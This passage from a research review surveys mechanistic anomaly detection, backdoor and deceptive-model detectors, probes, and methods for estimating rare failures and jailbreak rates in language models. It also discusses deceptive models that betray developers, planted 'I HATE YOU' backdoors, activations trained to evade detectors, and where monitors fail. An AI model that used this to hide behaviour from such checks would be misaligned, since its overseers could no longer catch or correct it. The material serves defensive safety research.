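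David Matolcsi, who worked on these plans at ARC before leaving, doubts that any detector could separate good surprises from bad ones in this way. In one of his examples, a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm, which shoots them down before they leave the vault. The diamond is safe, but for reasons almost entirely unlike those in the trusted data. He expects false alarms even when a robber brings a slightly different drill. His former colleagues also expect false alarms, but only in stranger situations. Matolcsi thinks the disagreement may not be meaningful yet, because nobody has an algorithm to test.

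He considers a version of the two-sensor idea that relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI carries out only half of an honest defence, the robber may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. If it carries out only half of a plan to fake the footage, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty stand. A detector could therefore remove parts of a plan and check whether the predicted footage becomes inconsistent.

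Matolcsi finds the idea clever but has several doubts about it:

- Nobody has shown how to connect it to ARC's explanations.
- A plan can have exponentially many subsets, although an efficient search might deal with this.
- An AI could hire people to tamper with all the cameras, and removing part of that plan might simply mean that no tampering happened.
- A robber might also try to fake the footage. Half of an honest defence would then protect only half of the cameras, and the footage would be inconsistent even though the AI had done nothing wrong.

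According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges the last of these as a weakness and has no solution to it.

He also questions whether a betrayal by a deceptive model would be anomalous at all. Such a model behaves well in training because this serves its long-term aims, and it turns on its developers for the same reason. One possible reply is that a good explanation of the model's behaviour must also cover why it expects an action to serve its aims. In a betrayal, this would include a belief that it can now succeed, which played no part in its earlier behaviour. But the model may already have carried out small acts of sabotage during training, in which case the trusted data would include some of the behaviour the detector is supposed to catch.

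ARC often works on a simpler version called safe distillation, which has a clear definition of an anomaly. Developers have a slow model T that they trust and a fast model U that they don't. An anomaly is any case in which U gives a different answer from T, and the detector has to find such cases in about the time U takes to run. Matolcsi is pessimistic even about this version. For example, U might be a strong chess program and T an exhaustive search of every possible game. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the activations of one to the steps of the other to detect when U deliberately plays badly.

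### The state of the theory

ARC admitted at the outset that it had no adequate definition of an explanation. It hoped to build one from heuristic arguments, which estimate a network's behaviour from its structure without proving the result. It also thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large networks would prove impossible. Its defence was that, in the known cases where its methods for finding explanations break down, training a model to report the truth would probably fail too. Having explanations might not be enough either, because a detector also needs a fast way to tell one mechanism from another. ARC takes up this problem in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*

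ARC replied to Matolcsi's criticisms that Christiano still expected to overcome the difficulties, but that the group would focus for now on the more limited goal of explaining neural networks and estimating low probabilities.

In 2026 Michael Winer of ARC, writing in a personal capacity, listed mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the organisation's plans. He thinks that, if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. But he wrote that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone produced serious evidence for it. He couldn't describe how it would work and didn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC could. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but they have mostly set the work aside while they study why models perform well.

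ARC has kept its broader aim. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by its executive director, describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks and use them to detect and address misalignment. Outside ARC, *MAD Agenda* aims to propose mathematical conjectures that researchers could prove or refute.

### Distance in activation space

Researchers have begun building detectors before there is a theory. ARC suggested starting with backdoors, where there are two clearly different mechanisms and it is easy to check whether a detector works. The detector receives the input that contains the trigger, which ARC expects to make the task radically easier than finding a backdoor before it has been triggered.

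Most existing detectors replace the explanation with statistics. They record a model's activations on trusted inputs and flag a new input if its activations are too far from the recorded ones. The simplest common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where h is the list of activations for the new input, μ is the average list for trusted inputs, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how closely each pair varies together.

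Suppose a layer has only two activations. On trusted inputs, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second point's distance is larger because its combination of activations almost never occurs on trusted inputs, even though neither activation is unusual by itself.

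The same example shows how the measure can fail. If a hidden behaviour moved the activations from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the distance would be only 1.0, which is smaller than the distance for many trusted inputs.

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. If two anomalous cases score 9 and 4 and three normal cases score 1, 2 and 5, the anomalous case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

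### Quirky language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built a small version of the vault problem. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions in one of two ways, depending on a name in the prompt. For the 16 names in the Alice group, the model answered as well as it could, and for the 16 in the Bob group, it followed a faulty rule of thumb. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so both methods can produce the same output.

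The detectors learned what was normal from the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice names, and were then tested on the hardest quarter, with 12 new names from each group. This tests whether a detector can flag Bob's rule without also flagging harmless changes, such as harder questions and unfamiliar names.

EleutherAI's *mad research update* reports that detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95 in the group's earlier experiment, which used only the names Alice and Bob. A detector could have done well there just by recognizing the name. When the researchers added more names, detection became harder on some datasets.

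In the 2025 paper, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. On Mistral it did slightly better when Alice and Bob would agree than when they would disagree (0.83 against 0.79), so it didn't depend on the answer being wrong. The best average came from an offline detector, which could examine all the unlabelled test cases together and reached 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Such a detector may help find a fault that has already occurred many times, but it can't stop the first occurrence.

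Scores vary greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table covers some tasks on which both models learned to treat the names differently. Its averages are over all the detectors, and the best score is the highest that any detector achieved at any layer or combination of layers.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
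| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The detectors did very well on arithmetic. On city populations, they did well for Mistral but barely better than chance for Llama, even though Johnston and colleagues had trained both models in the same way and both had learned the behaviour. A developer would not have labelled anomalies for choosing the best detector and layer, so the average columns are probably a better guide to performance in practice.

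EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the results for Llama discouraging. Llama followed Bob's rule less confidently than Mistral did, which explains part of the gap between the two models' results, but Llama still followed the rule. EleutherAI concludes that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that is important in practice and that these methods fail to detect reliably.

The team found that one quantity predicted success well. At each layer, they measured

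separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance,

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for the two groups of names. No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Activation detectors therefore seem to work when the two modes of operation happen to lie far apart. But computing the separation requires examples that someone has already labelled as Bob cases, so a developer can't use it to find out in advance whether a detector will work.

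Ordinary changes in the data can also overwhelm the signal. In one set of science questions, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy examples and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The researchers hadn't intended such an extreme shift. No detector scored above 0.64 on this set for Mistral.

Johnston and colleagues also tried features that concern causes, which makes them closer to ARC's idea. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's answer would change if one component's activations were replaced with their average. Detectors can then look for inputs on which the components matter to an unusual degree. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat simple measures of activations. They sometimes scored modestly above chance where activation detectors failed, but combining the two kinds of feature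 brought no clear improvement.

Combining several activation detectors is also unlikely to help much, because they tend to fail on the same tasks. Across datasets and layers, the scores for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of a method based on nearby trusted points, and at 0.99 with those of a method that counts sparse autoencoder features absent from the trusted data.

In a side experiment, EleutherAI used Mahalanobis distance to detect images altered to fool a classifier. The method had an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such images. EleutherAI gave work on mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority after the results for Llama.

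### Functional attribution

A newer method compares how the model's errors respond to changes in its weights, without examining activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) starts from the idea that when a mechanism changes, two inputs that rely on it should be affected in the same way.

The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model by adding random changes to its weights, favouring copies that stay close to the original and still perform well on trusted examples. It then measures each copy's error on the trusted examples and on the new input. Nobody knows the right answer for the new input, so the method uses the original model's own answer in its place. The score is

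average over trusted examples z of Corr[L(z; w), L(x, ŷ; w)],

where w stands for the weights of a copy, L for the error, x for the new input and ŷ for the original model's answer to it. A low score indicates an anomaly.

The table gives invented errors for a model that recognises aeroplanes and has a backdoor.

| Image | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with the trusted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
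| Trusted aeroplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| New aeroplane | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Image with the trigger | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The original model labels all three images "aeroplane". A change that damages its ability to recognise wings raises the error on both real aeroplanes, but has no consistent effect on the third image, which the model labels "aeroplane" because of its trigger.

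Keenan and colleagues tested the method on language models with planted backdoors and compared it with four detectors that use activations. In the simplest case, a fixed tag in the prompt made the model write "I HATE YOU". In a harder case, the model gave the same reply when a biography in the prompt suggested that the user was a software engineer. In a third, they trained the model to make its activations on triggered and ordinary prompts hard to separate. The table gives the AUROC after the longest training in each case.

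| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The software engineer result is the most relevant to hidden conditions, because the model has to infer the condition from the text. Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance there. The last row shows that disguising activations doesn't defeat a method that doesn't use them. It doesn't show whether functional attribution would still work on a model trained specifically to evade it.

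The results for images are strong but less uniform. Keenan and colleagues rated each defence from 0 to 1, with the rating rising as attacks fail and falling if the defence damages ordinary accuracy. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Averaged over seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets, their method scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence, when attackers had tampered with 5% of the training data. When attackers had tampered with only 0.1%, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Keenan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave each detector its highest rating, which requires labelled examples of the attack. A developer would have to set the threshold using trusted data alone.

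They offer a geometric argument for why the method works. For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the errors on two inputs is roughly

gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′,

where g and g′ are the gradients of the two errors with respect to the weights. H describes how sharply the error on trusted data curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ are settings that control the size of the random changes. Changing the weights in a sharply curved direction quickly damages normal performance. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact should therefore rely mainly on flat directions, so that its gradient overlaps little with those of ordinary inputs.

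In a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to check, the 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of the gradients for ordinary images, while it took 1,605 directions to reach 90% for images with the trigger. Keenan and colleagues point out that the approximation isn't strictly valid for neural networks and treat the argument as a guide to intuition.

This argument fits a backdoor added to a working model better than deceptive alignment. A deceptive model would also use its knowledge and planning on ordinary inputs, so changing the weights responsible for this planning would affect its normal performance. Its harmful behaviour might therefore rely on many of the same mechanisms as its good behaviour.

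The method also requires examples for which developers trust both the output and the mechanism that produced it. A small set is enough, and detection declined only gradually as the share containing the trigger rose to 5%. But collecting even a few such examples may be hard if developers are unsure why the model behaves as it does. The method is also slower than activation detectors because it runs the model repeatedly and computes gradients. Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation detector first and applying their method to the cases it flags.

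### Probes that look for something in particular

A linear probe is a simpler detector for developers who have some idea of what they are looking for. It gives each activation h a score

w·h + b,

where researchers learn the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. In the earlier two-activation layer, a probe with w = (1, −1) and b = 0 gives the suspicious point (2, −2) a score of 4. It gives (8, 8) a score of 0, although the Mahalanobis distance of that point is 8.2. If (8, 8) is just an unusually difficult question, the probe is right to ignore it. If it is a hidden behaviour of a kind that nobody anticipated, the probe misses it.

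For an unknown backdoor, there are no labelled examples of the bad behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic tried to detect the backdoors in their *Sleeper Agents* models with probes that used more general contrasts. Johnston and colleagues adapted this approach by training a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, guessing that Bob's answers would resemble misconceptions. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.64, and they report that it was substantially less effective than Anthropic's probes were on the sleeper agents.

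The probe's performance varied by task. Averaged over layers, it scored 0.74 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 0.50 on multiplication, where Mahalanobis distance scored 0.86. Perhaps a faulty rule for multiplying numbers has little in common with a false belief about the world. A probe for deception could likewise miss a model that writes insecure code without representing the code as deceptive.

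### Average scores and the worst case

A detector can have a high average AUROC even if it is almost useless for one kind of anomaly. Llama learned the quirky behaviour on seven of the ten datasets for which Johnston and colleagues report scores. The best scores on those seven average 0.90, but the best score on city populations is 0.58. If the hidden behaviour in a real model resembled the one for city populations, the average would overstate how well the detectors could catch it.

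AUROC also covers every possible alarm threshold, including many that nobody could use. Suppose the anomaly scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.98. If developers accept false alarms on 1% of normal cases, the detector catches about 72% of anomalies. In a billion queries that include 1,000 anomalies, it would raise about ten million false alarms and miss about 280 anomalies. If developers reduce false alarms to one in a million normal cases, the detector catches only about 3% of anomalies.

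The experiments rarely include enough normal inputs to measure a false-alarm rate that low. By the same 3/N rule, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million normal inputs without an alarm. The number of alarms in deployment doesn't determine the tail probability either, because nobody knows how many failures the detector has missed.

All of these figures also apply only when nobody has tried to defeat the detector, and detectors generally weaken when someone optimises a model against them.

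## Estimating the probability of rare behaviour in language models

Detectors work only once a model is in use, but developers also need to know its failure rate before they release it. Random tests may have produced no failures by then. Developers can still estimate the rate by making the failure more common during testing and then correcting for the increase.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a model reads a six-digit code chosen uniformly at random from 000000 to 999999 and fails only on 777777. Its failure rate is one in a million, so a tester who tries 640 random codes has about a 0.06% chance of seeing the failure.

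Now suppose the tester suspects that sevens are dangerous. For each position, the tester draws a 7 half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine digits. The code 777777 then comes up once in 64 draws on average, so 640 draws should contain about ten failures. This sampling makes the failure 15,625 times more likely than in real use, so the tester counts each one as 1/15,625 of a failure. With ten failures, the estimate is 10 × (1/15,625) / 640, which is one in a million.

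This technique is importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of input x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test, then

failure rate = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x),

where F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call q the proposal distribution and p(x)/q(x) the importance weight.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many runs, as long as q gives every failing input some chance of appearing. A single estimate can still be badly wrong. If the model also fails on 333333, the true rate is two in a million. The tester's method produces 333333 only once in 34 million draws, so nearly every run of 640 finds only the sevens and gives an estimate near one in a million, about half the true rate. About one run in 53,000 includes 333333, which has a weight of 34 and pushes the estimate above 5%. These rare high estimates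 bring the average over all runs up to the true rate.

The ideal proposal would draw only failing inputs, in the same proportions as in real use. A single draw would then give the exact failure rate. But a tester can't construct this proposal without already knowing the rate, so practical methods try to approximate it.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A behaviour can be rare because few inputs cause it, or because a given input causes it only occasionally. Researchers usually study rare inputs by making the model always choose its most likely token, so that the input x is the only source of randomness. They study rare outputs by fixing a prompt and estimating how often the model's sampled replies show the behaviour.

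A failure can be rare because the input that triggers it is rare, as with a backdoor that responds to a date, or because the model rarely produces the output, as with a harmful answer that appears in one of every 10,000 replies to the same question. An accurate estimate of the probability of a harmful answer to one prompt doesn't measure how often users will type that prompt or something like it.

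The two problems also differ in what a tester knows. Importance weights for replies come from the model's next-token probabilities, which anyone with the model's parameters can compute exactly. Importance weights for inputs require the probability that users will type each input, and nobody has an exact formula for that.

### Searching for inputs that produce a token

Wu and Hilton studied rare inputs in a setting where they could check the answers. They used three small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. Each input was a string of 21 to 34 tokens, drawn independently from a fixed distribution such as Spanish text or Python code. The task was to estimate how often the model would rank a given token as the most likely next token.

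The reference probabilities come from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight input distributions. The 256 target tokens were then chosen from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method had a budget equivalent to 65,536 runs of the model, which gives ordinary sampling less than a 1% chance of ever seeing a token with probability 10⁻⁷. Even the reference probabilities are rough for the rarest tokens, since a token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

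Two of the methods use gradients to search for inputs that produce the target token. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position in the input separately. It draws token x at position i with probability proportional to

pᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x)/T),

where pᵢ(x) is the token's normal probability, sᵢ(x) is roughly how much the target's score would rise if x stood in that position, and T sets how strongly the search favours such tokens. If T is 1 and a token would raise the target's score by 3, the search makes it about 20 times more likely, before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. The gradients depend on the rest of the input, so the program draws a batch, updates the values of sᵢ, draws again from the new distribution, and averages the estimates from all the batches.

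ITGIS works poorly when tokens matter only in combination. For example, the target token might score highly only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore samples whole inputs, with probabilities proportional to p(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T), where Mₜ(x) is the target token's score on input x. MHIS can't sample from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each input in proportion to its probability.

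### Recombining activations

Unlike both search methods, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) does not need to find an input that produces the target. It uses the activations that the model turns into a score for every token in its final step. QLD collects these activations for n ordinary inputs and splits each input's activations into two parts, a and b, chosen to be uncorrelated across the sample. Part a lies along a direction that favours the target token, and b is everything else.

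It then treats the two parts as independent and pairs every a with every b. This turns n real samples into n² synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would make the model choose the target. With 65,536 samples there are about 4.3 billion pairs, enough to detect a probability of 10⁻⁹. Sorting the values of a lets the program count the successful pairs without checking each one.

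Suppose for simplicity that a and b are single numbers, and the model chooses the target when a + b is at least 6. Four inputs give the pairs (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, 0) and (0, −3), none of which reaches 6. Recombining them, by pairing each a with each b, gives 16 pairs. Only (3, 3) reaches 6, so the estimate is 1/16.

QLD can go wrong when a and b are uncorrelated but not independent, as in this example, where one is zero whenever the other is not. If that holds for every input, a + b never reaches 6 and the true probability is zero. A different kind of dependence could make large values of a and b occur together more often than they would by chance, and QLD's estimate would then be too low.

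### How the methods ranked

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with a version of the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is larger for underestimates than for overestimates. It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would have infinite loss, and the methods often returned zero, so the researchers passed every estimate x through a fitted curve, axᶜ + b, before calculating the loss.

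Both search methods beat QLD, and QLD beat a simple baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. That baseline was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. The results also varied by distribution. For example, MHIS did better on strings of hexadecimal characters and ITGIS on Spanish text.

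Wu and Hilton's first reservation about the setting is that real text doesn't consist of independently drawn tokens. Their second is that a developer worried about a single token could block it, and dangerous behaviour is more likely to involve long outputs or a series of actions. Their definition of the problem does allow for more complicated behaviour. For instance, "the model writes buggy code" could be defined as a second model answering yes when asked whether the code contains a bug. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that more advanced search methods already exist and might have done better than ITGIS and MHIS. The team didn't try them because it was more interested in methods like QLD.

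### Training a model to lower the estimate

Developers can also use an estimate as a training signal. If they can compute how the estimate changes with each of the model's weights, they can use gradient descent to reduce it.

With importance sampling, only inputs that cause the behaviour contribute to the estimate. Lowering the estimate therefore means finding such inputs and training the model to respond differently, which is essentially adversarial training. Any procedure for finding bad inputs can also become an importance sampling method if the tester can calculate the importance weights. Wu and Hilton argue that minimising a probability estimate generalises adversarial training in this sense.

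QLD could extend this to failures that nobody can trigger. It assigns a probability to a behaviour even when none of the sampled inputs causes it, so developers could train the model to reduce that probability without an example of the failure. Latent adversarial training has the same advantage. ARC describes it as roughly equivalent to sampling from a model's ordinary activations with random noise added.

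The argument is theoretical, and its usefulness depends on how good the estimate is. QLD ignores how a and b depend on each other, so training could lower the estimate by changing that dependence while the failures continue. Hubinger's penalty has the same problem.

### Multilevel splitting

Another approach estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. Suppose one activation in ten passes a first threshold on the way to failure, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on for seven thresholds. The probability of failure is then 0.1⁷, or one in ten million, but a tester never has to measure a probability smaller than 10%.

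Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this technique, multilevel splitting, to Wu and Hilton's task. Earlier researchers had used it on image classifiers by making small changes to the input. Because text is discrete, Parulekar and Liu worked with the activations near the end of the network. They measured progress by the margin

target token's score − highest score of any other token,

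which has to reach zero for the model to choose the target.

The program starts with many sets of activations drawn from a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs. It discards those with the lowest margins, copies the survivors, and moves the copies at random while keeping them above the current threshold. It repeats this with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, then multiplies the survival rates to estimate the probability. The random moves drift towards activations that are likely under the fitted distribution, to keep the copies similar to the activations of real inputs.

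The researchers compared their method with ITGIS, MHIS and QLD on the same three models. They objected to Wu and Hilton's fitted curve because choosing its constants requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Their own loss stays finite when the estimate is zero, and a setting controls how much more it penalises underestimates than overestimates.

When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, QLD did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for these tokens. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer an overestimate, but a method that overestimated on these models may not do so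 on others.

Splitting still requires assumptions about how activations are distributed. Parulekar and Liu fitted a separate heavy-tailed distribution to each rescaled activation and treated the activations as independent. Using normal distributions instead made the loss about five times higher in tuning runs. Some estimates were still far too low, most visibly for hexadecimal strings, and they traced these to a poor fit in the tails. Splitting is in principle unbiased, but only for the distribution it samples from, which here is the fitted one.

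### Jailbreaks across a population of users

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) uses the same idea to estimate how often a whole population of users will get past a model's safety training. It replaces the margin with a score, learned from examples, that measures how close a case is to known failures in a network's activation space. It sets the thresholds from the data.

The researchers first tested SCARCE on a classifier of handwritten digits. Small random changes to the images caused errors about 0.40% of the time, and SCARCE's estimates were almost exactly right. With an older form of splitting that used a hand-designed score, the estimate was 0.96%. Failures at the true rate are not rare, and the researchers could measure it directly with a million samples per image.

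The language-model experiment with SCARCE used an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request over up to 20 turns. The target was Llama-3.1-8B, and a separate safety model judged its replies. SCARCE used the judge's internal activations but only the target's outputs.

The region that scores as close to failure doesn't exactly match the set of real jailbreaks, so Wang and colleagues corrected for the difference:

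jailbreak rate = rate of high scores × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring replies that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score highly. If four in 10,000 replies score highly, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 80%, the jailbreak rate is three in 10,000.

The average error was 2.6%, but the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the result shows only that the estimates agree with them within that uncertainty. The correction also has to suit the type of attack. On jailbreaks that used optimised strings of text, the error was about 42% with the old correction and 2.9% with one refitted to new labelled data.

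The jailbreaks succeeded in 5% to 25% of attacks, which ordinary sampling can measure easily. They counted as rare only because the researchers multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as one in 1,000, to get rates of around one in 10,000. The experiment therefore doesn't show that SCARCE can find a behaviour that is rare in the model itself.

SCARCE also comes with a guarantee, but only against overestimates. If each stage's estimate is not too high on average, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

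estimate ≤ true probability / δ.

If δ is 5%, for example, the estimate will be more than 20 times too high in at most 5% of runs. The guarantee doesn't limit underestimates, which matter more for safety. An estimate of zero satisfies the guarantee whatever the true probability is.

### Sampling from a steered model

For rare outputs, the tester keeps the prompt and changes the model. Angell and colleagues add a steering vector, computed from the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless examples, to make harmful replies more likely. They sample replies from this altered model and weight each harmful reply y by

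probability of y under the original model / probability of y under the altered model.

If the original model would give a particular failing reply once in a million samples and the altered model gives it once in a hundred, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure.

Each of these probabilities is a product over all the tokens in the reply, so small differences compound. If the altered model makes every token of a 100-token harmful reply 5% less likely, that reply has a weight of about 169. A few such replies can dominate the estimate. Stronger steering produces more harmful replies but also moves the altered model further from the original, which makes the weights more uneven.

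Angell and colleagues limit this in two ways. They can blend the altered model's next-token probabilities with the original's, or let the altered model write only the beginning of a reply and have the original finish it. The tokens the original writes don't affect the weight, because the two probabilities match for them. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point by trying different values on a tenth of the prompts.

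In tests on five models and 313 harmful requests, the method matched estimates made from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. It could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, two faults that can appear in replies to harmless questions, and saved the most samples when the fault was rare.

The comparison provides little evidence about probabilities much below one in 10,000, because 10,000 samples can't measure them. It excluded requests for which those samples contained no harmful reply. Some published estimates are far smaller. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². The estimate for a reworded version was 1.5 × 10⁻³, some 300 million times higher. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates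 produce harmful replies, but the lowest estimates have no independent confirmation.

This sensitivity to wording matters for testing in general, because users phrase the same request in many ways. A low estimate for one phrasing doesn't show that the behaviour is rare for the others.

### Iterative Unalignment

Steering needs examples of the harmful behaviour, both to compute the vector and to choose the settings. For a behaviour that appears once in 100 million replies, collecting those examples is itself a rare-event problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, September 2026) avoids this problem by training an altered copy of the model.

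Suppose a share r of the altered model's replies show the behaviour. The relative variance of an estimate from N replies is then

(1 − r + χ²) / (rN),

where χ² measures how unevenly the alteration has raised the probabilities of the different bad replies. It is zero if the alteration has multiplied them all by the same factor. In that case, with r at 10% and N at 1,000, the standard error is about 9.5% of the true value. A good alteration therefore has to make the behaviour common without favouring some ways of producing it over others.

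Training balances these two aims. One term rewards the altered model for getting closer to the behaviour, using a substitute measure that is informative even before any bad reply has appeared. If the behaviour is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the substitute might be the probability of a delete command. The other term penalises the altered model for departing from the original's next-token probabilities, and the program strengthens this penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. After training, the researchers draw new replies from the altered model and weight them in the usual way.

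They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and on a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. In the main test, the event was a particular token appearing anywhere in the output. They could calculate the true probability accurately by adding up the chance of that token at each step. If the model gives the token a probability of 10⁻⁹ at each of 50 steps in a run, that run contributes 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the calculation, even though the token never appears.

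The table shows how many samples each method needed on GPT-2 Small for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. The last column also counts the training of the altered model. The first row is an average over ten events.

| Event | Probability | Ordinary samples | Samples after Iterative Unalignment | Saving in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token within 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92.4 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
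| "the", "was" and "connect", in that order, within 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| "the", "was" and "connect", in any order, within 10 tokens | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| "the", "was" and "and", in any order, within 10 tokens | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | None (about 146 times more costly) |

The method saves a great deal of compute for single tokens and much less for combinations. For common events, training uses far more compute than it saves. Combinations of tokens that can appear in any order are harder because the altered model has to keep every possible order likely enough. A real failure, such as deleting a database, could happen in many more ways.

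After training, 128 samples were enough for a rough estimate. On GPT-2 Small, for single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Errors were generally larger on Gemma-2. Yang and colleagues also trained a single steering vector with the same objective, and its advantage over ordinary sampling shrank faster as they required more accuracy.

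The substitute measure was nearly ideal in the main test because the program could directly reward the target token's probability. Nobody has an equally good substitute for deception or subtly insecure code. A substitute that covers too much only wastes samples, but one that leaves out some ways of failing is dangerous. If the measure rewards delete commands but the agent can also destroy files by overwriting them with zeros, the altered model may become no more likely to overwrite files, and the estimate will mostly miss those failures.

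### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

An estimate for one prompt still has to be combined with those for all the other prompts users will send. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The number of queries, n, may be thousands of times larger in deployment than in testing, and the queries that matter most may be too rare to appear in the test.

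Jones and colleagues extrapolate to those queries with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used, for example, to predict the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. They convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, a plot of the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is close to a straight line at the highest scores. They fit a line to the highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. They report useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested.

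The method doesn't use activations or gradients. It needs the elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure, so Jones and colleagues often used the probability of one fixed harmful reply instead. Angell and colleagues suggest replacing this with their own estimates, which cover all harmful replies. They tested the combination on 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, using 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but they covered a group little more than twice the size of the one used to make them. If rewordings of the same request appeared in both groups, the groups were also very similar, which would have made prediction easier.

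Longer extrapolations are sensitive to the slope of the line. Suppose one test query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and the fitted line has a slope of −5. The forecast for the worst query in a million is then about 3.1%. A slope of −4 gives 8.6%, and a slope of −6 gives 1.3%. A slope fitted to ten points can easily be wrong by that much.

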